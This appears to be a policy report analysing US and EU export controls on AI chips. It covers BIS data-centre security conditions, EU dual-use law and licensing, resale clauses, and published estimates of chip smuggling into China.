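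This admission was damaging sixteen months after the permit rule, but the rule was never likely to produce such a list. It applies when chips leave or pass through the country, and it relies on the shipper to come forward. Customs forms name importers, but their product codes do not distinguish an H100 server from many other computers.

BIS will soon have much of the information on where chips sent to Malaysia have gone, because licence applications identify the buyer and suppliers to American-owned data centres must report their deliveries. Malaysian inspectors could use these records to check whether the servers are still where the buyer said they would be. Article 5.2 obliges Malaysia to cooperate with the United States on export controls, but does not require the United States to share this information with Malaysia.

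## What a technology security requirement asks of a data centre

When the EU promised in August 2025 to match American security requirements, the closest thing to a model was a set of conditions that BIS had written for foreign data centres. Operators that met them could buy AI chips without a separate licence for each order. The conditions cover physical details, such as windows, as well as the owners' investments in China. BIS has since dismantled most of the system they belonged to.

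### Approving the operator once

BIS already ran a programme for "validated end users", companies in China and India that it had vetted in advance. In October 2024, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) opened the programme to data centres. After an operator passes one thorough review, its suppliers can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. The scheme excluded countries under a US arms embargo and covered only those for which AI chips needed a licence, so at first it hardly concerned the EU.

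The applicant gives BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids this, and discloses any dealings with companies on US sanctions lists. It describes its guards, network and staff rules, and explains how much computing power each use will need. Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy assess the application. The applicant must accept on-site reviews by US officials, and its government is expected to assure the US government that the technology will be safe.

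If the officials agree, BIS sends a letter listing the permitted goods and the conditions. One example BIS gave was a promise not to provide computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". BIS was thus willing to restrict the renting of computing power in 2024, two years before it did so by a general rule. Every six months the operator reports its stock of chips, who received them, how it uses them and who its customers are. It may move the chips only between its own approved sites.

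In a large data centre, one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may employ the guards. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says the owner of the chips should apply. If the owner cannot vouch for the other companies, it must name them to BIS and may have to obtain their written assurances.

An operator accepts these requirements because it gets its chips faster and more reliably in return. The scheme therefore works only where buyers would otherwise need licences.

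### Ten members inside, seventeen outside

In January 2025 BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to all countries with the AI Diffusion Rule, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS argued that exports carried some risk of theft or diversion, even to trustworthy buyers in allied countries. It also wanted the largest clusters of chips, which companies use to train the most advanced models, to be located where this risk was low.

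The rule exempted most buyers in 18 partner countries, ten of them in the EU: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It kept the strict rules for China and other embargoed countries. The remaining countries, including the other 17 EU members, could buy limited quantities.

Small orders were easy even there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives the limit as a TPP of 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s. Larger orders counted towards a national allocation, which BIS set at 790 million for the years 2025 to 2027:

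790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A government could double its basic allocation by reaching an arrangement with Washington. But one of the AI gigafactories the Commission now wants, with 100,000 chips, would need twice the basic allocation if it were in Poland and bought H100s, and more than four times the basic allocation if it bought B200s.

Chips for a validated operator did not count towards the national allocation. BIS said that the caps should encourage operators to accept its security conditions. It now offered two kinds of validated status. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, universal status let a company build data centres around the world under one authorisation, but only companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 partner countries could apply. A company headquartered in Poland could get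 only national status, which had its own limits on computing power and required an arrangement between the Polish and US governments.

This division conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods and services are supposed to move freely and companies can set up in any member state. To use the exemption, a German cloud company had to certify that it would not transfer the chips to a company located or headquartered outside the partner countries without BIS's permission. It also had to promise not to rent such a company enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. It could therefore sell used servers to a French company but needed BIS's permission to sell them to a Polish one. The restrictions still applied if the Polish company built a data centre in Frankfurt, because BIS considered where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located.

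The EU treaties would forbid Germany from imposing such a restriction, but they do not bind the United States. On the day BIS released the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected that it restricted access for some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that unlimited sales were in the US interest.

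BIS had said it chose partners whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. The first criterion is a weak reason for treating Austria differently from Belgium, since both apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports, though one country may enforce it better. The second might favour countries with a larger AI industry, but BIS did not show how any country had met or failed to meet it. The caps would also have been hard to enforce. Customs officers do not routinely check goods travelling between Berlin and Warsaw, so BIS would have depended on German sellers to keep their promises.

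### Windows, guards and shareholders

A Warsaw cloud company seeking validated status for a data centre with 10,000 H100s would have had to meet the conditions BIS set out in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

The data centre could not have windows in its server rooms. It would need either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. The company's cyber security would have to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, as well as several further controls. An assessor recognised by the FedRAMP office would have to confirm this every year.

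The company could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country, or for a company on the Entity List. A former employee of an ordinary Chinese company would need extra vetting. The embargoed countries also include Iraq, so the ban would cover an engineer who once worked for a ministry in Baghdad and has since become a Polish citizen.

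BIS also set conditions on the operator's ownership and its ties to China. The operator would have to show that China had no control or influence over it, and that it did not depend on Chinese AI chips or certain Chinese network equipment. It would have to follow the US rules on investing in Chinese technology as if it were an American company, and report shareholdings by Chinese companies. BIS exempted very small shareholdings, but only if the operator's shares traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries. Poland was not one of them, so an operator traded mainly in Warsaw would have to report even a single share held by a Chinese company.

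The company would keep a record of who held each shipment of chips on its way to the data centre, inspect the shipment on arrival and report any theft or tampering within 30 days. On 1 February and 1 August each year, it would send BIS a count of the chips at every site, including those lost, broken, moved or sold. It would also need procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips and to dispose of them safely. BIS could inspect the company's records and buildings.

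Companies with universal status faced limits on where they could install their chips. A French operator could place at most a quarter of its AI computing power outside the group of partner countries, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it. If it owned 100,000 H100s, it could install no more than 7,000 in Poland, which was outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, so an American cloud company that wanted to expand in Europe might first have had to build more at home.

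Some conditions protected AI models rather than chips. If someone could extract an advanced model's parameters through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model of 700 gigabytes, this works out at only about 44 kilobytes a second:

700,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 44,400 bytes per second

The shipment records and half-yearly counts directly address re-export, because they would reveal a missing server within months. FedRAMP High helps keep out thieves and hackers but does much less to stop an owner from selling the servers to Shenzhen. The investment rules serve a wider American policy towards China. Šefčovič described the purpose of the EU's promise as stopping chips from leaving Europe unlawfully. If that were the EU's only aim, it could leave out most of the listed requirements.

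### A standard nobody had to meet

The requirements on basic security, AI-specific cyber security and staff were due to apply from 15 January 2026, but BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so the deadline had no effect. Supplement No. 10 was still published in August 2026. The EU could therefore have looked up a complete set of American requirements when it made its promise, although BIS had already disowned the rule that contained them.

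When BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing, as Morrison Foerster note, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. Neither sets a security standard for data centres. BIS also amended Part 748 of the regulations, which contains the validated end-user scheme, but its summary does not mention the scheme. The conditions on storing and training advanced models can no longer work as written, because BIS abolished the model category they referred to. It also removed the national caps and the exemption for 18 partners. The October 2024 scheme predates the Diffusion Rule, so repealing that rule need not affect it.

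BIS can still write any of the old conditions into an individual licence. But most of the duties it has added in 2026, in its China sales policy and its data-centre control, concern the people who use the chips. It has no general rule about the windows, guards or staff of an ordinary data centre in Frankfurt.

For the EU, this leaves two main readings of "in line with those of the United States". If the phrase means the American requirements of August 2025, the EU promised to copy a system that would have treated 17 of its own members less favourably than the rest. If it means whatever the United States requires at any given time, the EU could satisfy most of it by checking customers, but few legislators would want to write a law that has to change whenever BIS changes its requirements.

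### What the United Arab Emirates gave and got

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an example of the exchange with a country that does need licences. BIS had required licences for AI chip exports to the UAE since 2023 because of the risk of diversion, and G42, the country's leading AI company, had close business ties to China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei's equipment. The two companies also signed an agreement on security practices, with assurances to the US and UAE governments.

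When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a campus for AI data centres there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. American companies were to operate the data centres and sell their cloud services from them. The UAE committed to aligning its national security rules more closely with those of the United States and to preventing diversion. It also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that reports of chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia came while both countries were still under restrictions for diversion risk.

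In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship more chips to its data centres in the UAE. In November it authorised the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Even at the TPP of the older B200, 35,000 chips would total 1.26 billion, well above what the Diffusion Rule would have allotted to the whole of the UAE through 2027 without validated status or a special arrangement. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but did not publish them.

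In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, a group of close partners that already included most EU members. The older licence requirement for AI chips exempted countries in that group, even if they were also on the missile technology list, as the UAE was. BIS restored that requirement in November. If the exemption came back with it, ordinary buyers in Abu Dhabi no longer need a licence, while buyers in Singapore and Malaysia now do. The headquarters test and the control on serving Chinese customers still apply in all three places.

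The sequence of approvals was sensible. Washington approved an American operator's order before G42's, and it released the chips in portions, so it could have stopped if G42 had broken its promises. But outsiders cannot judge how good the safeguards were, because the detailed conditions are secret. The UAE also offered investments on a scale that few countries could match, so its success in getting the chips is weak evidence that security measures alone are enough.

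The promotion also has a drawback for BIS. While each delivery needed a licence, BIS could attach conditions to it and refuse the next one. Existing licences may still bind their holders, but for new deliveries without a licence BIS has to rely on its general rules, its agreements with the government and the threat of reversing the promotion. Most EU countries didn't need a licence to begin with, so their governments had little reason to offer Washington the concessions that the UAE made.

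### What a European data centre already does

European operators also have security duties under EU law, mainly the NIS2 Directive, which was adopted in 2022 and which member states must write into national law. It covers medium-sized and large providers of cloud and data-centre services, and a Commission regulation of October 2024 specifies what they must do. The table compares these duties with the American conditions of January 2025.

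| Matter | American conditions | EU cyber security law | What would be new in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Patrols or alarms with a 15-minute response; no windows around the servers | Physical protection in proportion to the risk | Fixed specifications |
| Cyber security | FedRAMP High, with a yearly outside assessment | Risk management, independent reviews and incident reports | An American standard and American-approved assessors |
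| Staff | Exclusion of people with certain former employers; extra vetting for others | Background checks where the job calls for them | Exclusion based on past work for particular states |
| Suppliers | No dependence on Chinese AI chips | Assessment of each supplier's security | A ban by country of origin |
| Customers | Checks on who they are and how they use the chips | No general duty to check for military or Chinese use | Nearly all of it |
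| Chips | A count for BIS every six months | An inventory that the operator keeps | Regular reports to a government |
| Inspection | Audits by BIS | Inspections by national authorities | Access for foreign officials |
| Location | Limits on the share installed in certain countries | None | All of it |

The first two rows would add more paperwork than security. After a serious attack, a German data centre must already warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Large providers that neglect their duties risk fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many also hold certificates under national schemes such as Germany's C5 or France's SecNumCloud. Requiring FedRAMP High as well would mostly mean paying American-approved assessors to check the same security measures again. A mutual recognition agreement for certificates would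 be cheaper.

The larger difference is that NIS2 aims to protect a service and the people who depend on it from attacks and failures, while the American conditions aim to protect the United States from some of the service's customers and occasionally its owner. A data centre could rent all its chips to a company in Shenzhen without breaching NIS2. Its inventory would also be little help if the operator itself diverted chips, because nobody outside the company regularly checks the list against the machines.

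Staff checks would cause more legal trouble than their place in the table suggests. European data protection law lets employers collect information about applicants' pasts only with a proper legal basis and only as far as necessary. Excluding everyone who once worked for any of some twenty governments would be hard to defend under that standard, and might in some cases be indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. Assessing each person with access to the servers would be easier to justify and probably more useful, since a bribed technician may never have worked abroad.

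Banning Chinese equipment is a more familiar idea in Europe than it used to be. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. However, the proposal is meant to address sabotage and espionage, so it would not necessarily cover a Chinese AI chip that an operator bought because it was cheap.

Counting chips would be the simplest American condition to adopt. EU energy law already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site with 50 such servers, or 400 chips, would have to report. That is little more than half the number at which BIS's control on Chinese customers begins. The Commission could ask the same sites for the number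 and type of their AI chips, though it would need a new legal basis, because the present one covers energy. National inspectors could then visit a few sites and check the reported numbers against the chips installed there.

An operator could agree by contract to let American inspectors count its servers, if the national government did not object. Letting them examine what customers were doing would be harder, because the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing data held in the EU where this would conflict with European or national law. BIS's 2025 conditions gave it the right to audit records and facilities itself, but under a European scheme it would probably have to rely on a German or Polish official's account of what was in the building.

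## What EU law can control and what it leaves to member states

Regulation 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, is the main EU law under which customs officers could hold a shipment of AI chips. It governs exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of such exports in 2024, or 3 per cent of EU goods exports to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

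### One list and 27 licensing systems

Annex I to the Regulation lists the controlled items for the whole EU. A company exporting a listed item from the EU needs an authorisation, normally from the member state where it has its seat. For most items, a general EU authorisation covers sales to close partners such as Britain, Japan and the United States. For other destinations, the national authority considers the intended use, the risk of diversion and its country's foreign and security policy, so two authorities can reach different decisions on the same sale. If another member state has refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years, the authority must consult that state but may still approve the sale.

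Member states also enforce the Regulation and set the penalties. The necessary powers and procedures come from national laws, such as the *Act on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added AI chips to the common list on 15 November 2025. Some complete servers probably needed a licence already, under an older entry for high-performance computers. The new entry, 3A501, covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and a companion entry covers the computers that contain them. The EU uses the American formula for TPP, which ignores the sparsity shortcut. The H100, with a TPP of 15,832, is well above the EU threshold. But the American threshold for the strictest category is 4,800, and some chips fall between the two. For example, Nvidia's A100, the H100's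 predecessor, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The EU text contains what looks like a copying error. A technical note illustrates the threshold of 6,000 with two speeds meant to reach it, 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first is right (750 × 8 = 6,000), but the second gives the American figure (300 × 16 = 4,800). Presumably the drafters adapted the American note and forgot to change 300 to 375. The A100 meets the mistaken example but not the threshold, so a careful exporter would have asked the licensing authority which one it applied.

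The Commission's next update took effect on 20 November 2026, one day after BIS's rule on data centres. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by a German software company, the update expanded the range of chips in entry 3A501. It is therefore very unlikely to have removed the H100, but a company selling weaker chips should check the new entry rather than rely on the figure of 6,000.

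The EU's control is broader than the American one in one respect. As AEB points out, exporting a listed item from the EU always requires an authorisation, whereas BIS requires a licence for AI chips only for certain countries, buyers and uses. A Frankfurt company that sells an H100 server to a university in Chile needs a German authorisation but ordinarily no American licence. The server shipped from Frankfurt to Singapore in the earlier example also needed a German authorisation, so German customs officers could have held it without relying on US law.

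### How the chips got past Wassenaar

The EU normally takes its control list from four international export control groups. Most of the electronics entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 to replace the committee through which Western governments had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China. Members adopt common lists by consensus, and each government applies them under its own law. The arrangement is not a treaty, and no member can overrule another's licensing decisions.

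Under Wassenaar's consensus rule, any member can block a new entry, and Russia has an obvious interest in blocking controls on technology it wants to buy. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reports that Russia has repeatedly vetoed additions. Members still agree on some decisions, and the latest EU update includes decisions from 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). But the chip entry in the previous year's update was among the items on which members could not agree. That earlier update also introduced controls on quantum computers and several kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*.

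This was a problem because the Commission cannot list an item merely because it considers the item dangerous. Article 17 of the Regulation requires changes to the list to conform to commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the international regimes or by ratifying treaties (quoted in European Commission, 2025). The member states therefore made an additional commitment among themselves, and on 23 May 2025 they informed the Commission that they had all accepted it, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission then gave the new items their own numbers, such as 3A501 for the chips.

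This may not satisfy Article 17. A company refused a licence could argue that governments do not act "as members" of Wassenaar when they adopt a control that Wassenaar has not agreed to. The Commission could answer that some members may commit themselves to more than the group has. Parliament and the Council also had two months to object, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains, and the update went through. A court would probably side with the Commission. But the method avoids Russia's veto only if all 27 EU governments agree, so any one of them might be able to block the next addition.

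The dates also show that the EU did not list AI chips in return for the tariff deal, because the governments had accepted the commitment two months before Turnberry and three months before the joint statement. The Commission could still present the entry to Washington as a security requirement "in line with those of the United States", since it uses the American formula. That claim would be fair for exports from the EU.

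### Weaker chips, brokers and transit

The Regulation's catch-all clause covers chips below the threshold. An exporter needs an authorisation for an unlisted item if the national authority has told it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part in illegally exported military goods. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority. Member states may extend this duty to exporters that only suspect such a use. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists the national rules so that companies can compare them.

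The clause is weakest for China, the country that matters most here. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration by EU heads of government, but under the Regulation an arms embargo counts only if it comes from a formal decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. It is therefore doubtful whether the provision on military use covers A100s for a Chinese army laboratory. The provision on weapons of mass destruction would cover them if the laboratory worked on nuclear warheads, but not if it worked on drones.

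A member state can fill such gaps with a national list, for reasons of public security or human rights, as the Netherlands has done for chipmaking machines. One state's list does not automatically bind exporters in another. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), other members can require authorisations for the same items once the Commission has published the list. Under Article 10, they do so case by case, by informing the exporter that the item may serve a use of concern.

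The rules on brokering and transit are narrower than those on exports. A dealer in Paris who arranges a sale of H100s from Singapore to Shenzhen counts as a broker even though the chips never enter Europe. But the dealer needs an authorisation only if the French authorities have warned that the chips may be for one of the uses in the catch-all clause. A dealer who knows of such a use must report it. If chips pass through Frankfurt on their way from Taiwan to Central Asia, the German authorities may stop them on the same grounds. An ordinary commercial order from a Chinese cloud company would usually fall outside both rules, unless a member state's national law goes further.

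The Regulation also does not treat renting out remote access to chips as an export. It covers sending controlled software or technology abroad electronically, but a customer who rents access to a chip receives neither. The EU would need a new law to match BIS's rule on remote access.

### From Dublin to Almaty by way of Budapest

Suppose a company in Dublin sells 50 servers containing a total of 400 H100s to a distributor in Budapest. The distributor sells them to a trader in Almaty, Kazakhstan, who sells them to a company in Urumqi, in western China.

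The servers can travel from Dublin to Budapest without a licence. Transfers within the EU generally need one only for the particularly sensitive items in Annex IV, which do not include AI chips. The Irish seller only has to state on the commercial documents that the servers are subject to control if they leave the EU. If the seller already knows that the servers will go on to Kazakhstan unchanged, Ireland can choose to require a licence for the shipment to Budapest.

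The sale to Almaty is an export, so the distributor needs permission from the Hungarian authorities. If the servers were still in Dublin when the distributor applied, Hungary would have to consult Ireland, which would have ten working days to raise a binding objection. Once the servers are in a warehouse in Budapest, Ireland loses this right. A distributor that expects Ireland to object can therefore avoid a binding objection by moving the servers to Hungary before it applies. If Ireland had recently refused a nearly identical sale, Hungary would still have to consult it, but could approve the sale anyway.

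EU law generally stops at the next sale. The trader in Almaty is not an EU exporter and is selling goods that are already outside the EU. Hungary can only ask in advance for a statement of end use, in which the trader promises not to resell the servers without consent. If the trader breaks the promise, the Hungarian authorities can refuse the distributor's next application. They can prosecute the distributor if it lied to them, but they have no export control case against the trader. Under US law, by contrast, the sale to Urumqi is a re-export for which the trader needs a licence. (EU customs law has a "re-export" too, but it means foreign goods leaving the EU without ever having entered its market.)

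The free movement of goods makes this difference more serious because it gives the seller some choice over which national authority decides whether the servers can leave the EU. The EU cannot track them after that, so it depends on that authority making a good decision. An EU-wide list ensures that Hungary requires an authorisation, but not that Hungary and Ireland assess the trader in the same way.

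### The clause against resale to Russia

The EU has gone further in its sanctions against Russia. In December 2023 the Council added Article 12g to Regulation 833/2014. Since 20 March 2024, it has required exporters of certain goods to forbid their buyers by contract to re-export them to Russia or for use there. The goods include firearms, aviation equipment and "common high priority items" that Russia needs for its weapons, which are listed by customs code. One of these codes covers processors. A contract to sell AI chips from Budapest to Almaty therefore needs a clause forbidding re-export to Russia, even if it has no clause about China. Sales to partner countries such as Japan and the United States are exempt.

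The contract must include adequate remedies for a breach. In the Commission's model clause, the buyer promises not to sell to Russia directly or indirectly, to do its best to keep later buyers from doing so, and to monitor them. If the buyer breaks the promise, the seller can end the contract and demand a penalty. The seller must also tell its national authorities about any breach it learns of.

This avoids much of the dispute over jurisdiction that the United States has with its allies, because the EU regulates only its own exporter and the trader in Almaty accepts the restriction as a condition of the sale. But relying on a contract makes enforcement weak. The exporter has to bring the claim, perhaps in a foreign court and against a good customer that has already paid. A company that buys from the trader has no contract with the exporter and may never have heard of the clause.

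It is hard to say how well the clause works. A fall in sales to Central Asia after March 2024 would not prove much, because sellers and buyers were under other pressures too. In December 2023, for example, the United States began to threaten foreign banks that financed trade with Russia's military industry. Breaches are also likely to go unnoticed unless exporters look for them. As well as relying on contracts, the Council of the EU restricts trade with named buyers. In *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), dated 25 November, it added 15 entities linked to Russia's military industry. The Dual-Use Regulation has no comparable list.

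The EU could write a similar clause for AI chips, but it could not simply replace "Russia" with "China". The Russia clause supports a ban on EU companies selling these goods to Russia, whereas they may sell H100s to China if a member state authorises it. It would be hard to justify forbidding a trader in Almaty to make a sale for which a company in Dublin could obtain a licence. A more sensible clause would require the buyer to ask the authority that licensed the original export for consent before reselling the chips outside an agreed group of countries.

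National authorities can already make such a clause a condition of a licence. A common rule would mainly prevent buyers from choosing the member state with the easiest terms. It would also suit AI chips better than most high-priority items, because a server costs hundreds of thousands of euros and it is worth a seller's time to ask where it is. But the clause would not stop a buyer from renting the chips to a company in China unless the contract also covered rental.

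### Who could carry out the EU's promise

The Commission negotiated the joint statement with the United States, but it cannot issue or refuse export licences for chips. Most of the powers needed to carry out the promise belong to other institutions.

| Measure | Who decides | Who can prevent it | Possible use for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding items to the common list | The Commission, once member states have accepted a commitment | In practice any government beforehand; Parliament or the Council afterwards | Licences for weaker chips |
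| Amending the Dual-Use Regulation | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | The Commission, a majority in Parliament or a blocking minority in the Council | Resale clauses, customer checks, limits on renting |
| Adopting sanctions | The Council, with a unanimous foreign policy decision | Any government | Bans on named buyers or countries |
| Adopting a national list | One member state | That member state | Licences for exports from that country |
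| Deciding on a licence | The national authority | That authority; sometimes another member state | Refusals and conditions on resale |

The first route is the quickest way to add a few more chips to the list. In 2025 it took less than six months from the governments' commitment to the new entry. The joint statement alone is not enough, because it is neither a treaty nor a commitment under one of the regimes. The Commission holds this power for only five years at a time. The first period ended in September 2026, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argued for a tacit extension. The report was due nine months before the period ended but came less than seven weeks before. Parliament and the Council still let the November update through.

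The EU would need ordinary legislation for anything beyond the list, such as the security of data centres. A proposal needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments in the Council, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so a single country could not block it. Parliament could refuse its consent or add conditions, as it did with the tariff law. Legislation might also take a long time. The Commission proposed the present Dual-Use Regulation in September 2016, and Parliament and the Council did not adopt it until May 2021.

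Sanctions are faster when governments agree, and the Council only has to inform Parliament. But all 27 member states would have to agree that sales of AI chips to China warrant sanctions, which seems unlikely at present. National governments also have a legal argument for keeping control, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. That responsibility does not exempt them from EU trade law, but it makes them reluctant to let the Commission judge individual buyers.

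### Whether to move power to Brussels

The Commission has so far mainly asked governments to coordinate their use of these powers. Its January 2024 white paper suggested common controls on items blocked in the international regimes, a forum for senior officials and politicians, and better coordination of national lists. The first idea led to the chip entry of 2025. In April 2025, the Commission issued a recommendation on coordination, which *The EU Commission Recommends Member States' Data Sharing* (Leeson, 2025) describes as a set of voluntary standards and guidelines. A government can therefore still introduce a new control without warning other member states, or disregard the controls they introduce.

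A more ambitious reform is possible, but no legislation has been proposed. In July 2026 the Commission opened a public consultation, the *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, on whether the Dual-Use Regulation remains fit for purpose. According to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026), the Commission said changes might be needed to address new security threats and reduce the burden on businesses. The consultation was due to close on 15 October.

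According to Holland High Tech, the Commission argues that common controls are more effective and transparent and put companies on an equal footing. They can also shield a single country from outside pressure. If the Netherlands restricts an export alone, China can punish Dutch companies, and the United States can press the Dutch government without dealing with the other 26 member states. The route through Budapest is another reason for common controls, because a strict authority in Dublin achieves little if the same servers can leave from another member state.

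In the 2025 update, the Commission decided what is on the list, but national authorities still decide on licences and national customs officers still inspect shipments. Holland High Tech therefore overstates the change when it describes the update as centralising enforcement in Brussels. There are good reasons to leave licensing and inspections to member states. The evidence against a buyer often comes from an intelligence service, which may be willing to share it with a few trusted partners but not with 26 other governments and the Commission. National officials also know their exporters, and voters can hold national ministers responsible for an export that ends up in a weapon.

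Centralisation might also make American pressure more effective. At present the Commission has no power to refuse a sale, and it can tell US officials so. If it had that power, they would need to persuade or threaten only one institution to change policy in all 27 countries. People who want stricter EU controls may find this less worrying, but it weakens the claim that a common policy always protects member states.

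The case for central control is stronger for the list of controlled goods than for individual licences. The Commission can obtain the technical knowledge needed to decide whether an H100 is sensitive as easily as a government can, and the answer should not differ between member states. Judging a trader in Almaty, however, may depend on secret information that only one country has. The most useful reform would therefore be a modest one that lets the country from which AI chips have recently come keep its right to object after they move to another member state. Ireland could then still stop a sale to that trader, without the Commission having to issue any licences.

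## How chips are diverted and how diversion is detected

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks lawful, to a buyer who lies about what will happen to the goods or leaves something out. For example, a trader in Almaty who plans to resell servers to Urumqi is unlikely to tell the distributor in Budapest. The export papers are in order when the servers leave. Finding the servers later means searching warehouses and data centres where the seller's government has no authority.

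### Shell companies and working data centres

The simplest method is to buy through a shell company registered outside China mainly to place orders. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) assumes that such companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. Larger operations can use a genuine cloud company as a front. It has a data centre and perhaps real customers, so it can order thousands of chips directly from a server maker, keep some and re-export the rest. This is harder to detect because an inspector will find working servers.

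Either kind of buyer may have to assure the supplier that it is the end user, or that it will not pass the servers on. If the servers are resold through one or two more countries, the final seller is not the buyer who gave that assurance, and some of the dealers involved may not know where the goods are going. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, has mapped routes through South-East Asia and purchases by Chinese universities.

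Once the chips are in China, dealers can trade them openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. Many advertise, so researchers can count the advertisements.

### Estimates between 10,000 and 1.6 million

CNAS (2023) forecast that people linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It said the number would ideally stay in the tens or hundreds. Its 2025 paper estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024.

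CNAS reached this figure by simulation. The researchers chose a range they considered plausible for each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders. A computer then repeatedly drew a random value from every range and calculated the total. The median was about 140,000, but the plausible totals ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers may well advertise chips they do not have or that another dealer is also offering.

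The most thorough estimate since then is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It counts a more powerful chip as several H100s, depending on its speed.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. One starts with allegations in indictments and the press, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts this figure, because many allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China, and then scales it up to account for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption is that journalists and authorities have detected a quarter of the total, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. But it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent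 plausible (a footnote gives 60 instead of 80), so ten detected chips could imply a total of anywhere from about 12 to 100. The median estimate by this method is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China, between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. Epoch then adds an amount for chips that never pass through a dealer, which brings the total to 700,000. It averages the two results, giving more weight to the one based on allegations, and this narrows the range. Averaging is sound if the errors in the two methods are unrelated, but both methods use some of the same news reports, so the uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

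The table shows three estimates as Epoch compares them, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The newsletter ChinaTalk published the middle one.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

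The three figures are close but not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch modelled its count of dealers on CNAS's work.

On Epoch's figures, China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents lawfully or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would make up 19 per cent of its total at the low end of the range, 35 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the high end. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a useful supplement for Chinese AI companies or their main source of computing power. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips is more than 380 times the 758 H100s at which BIS considers a data centre's service to Chinese customers significant.

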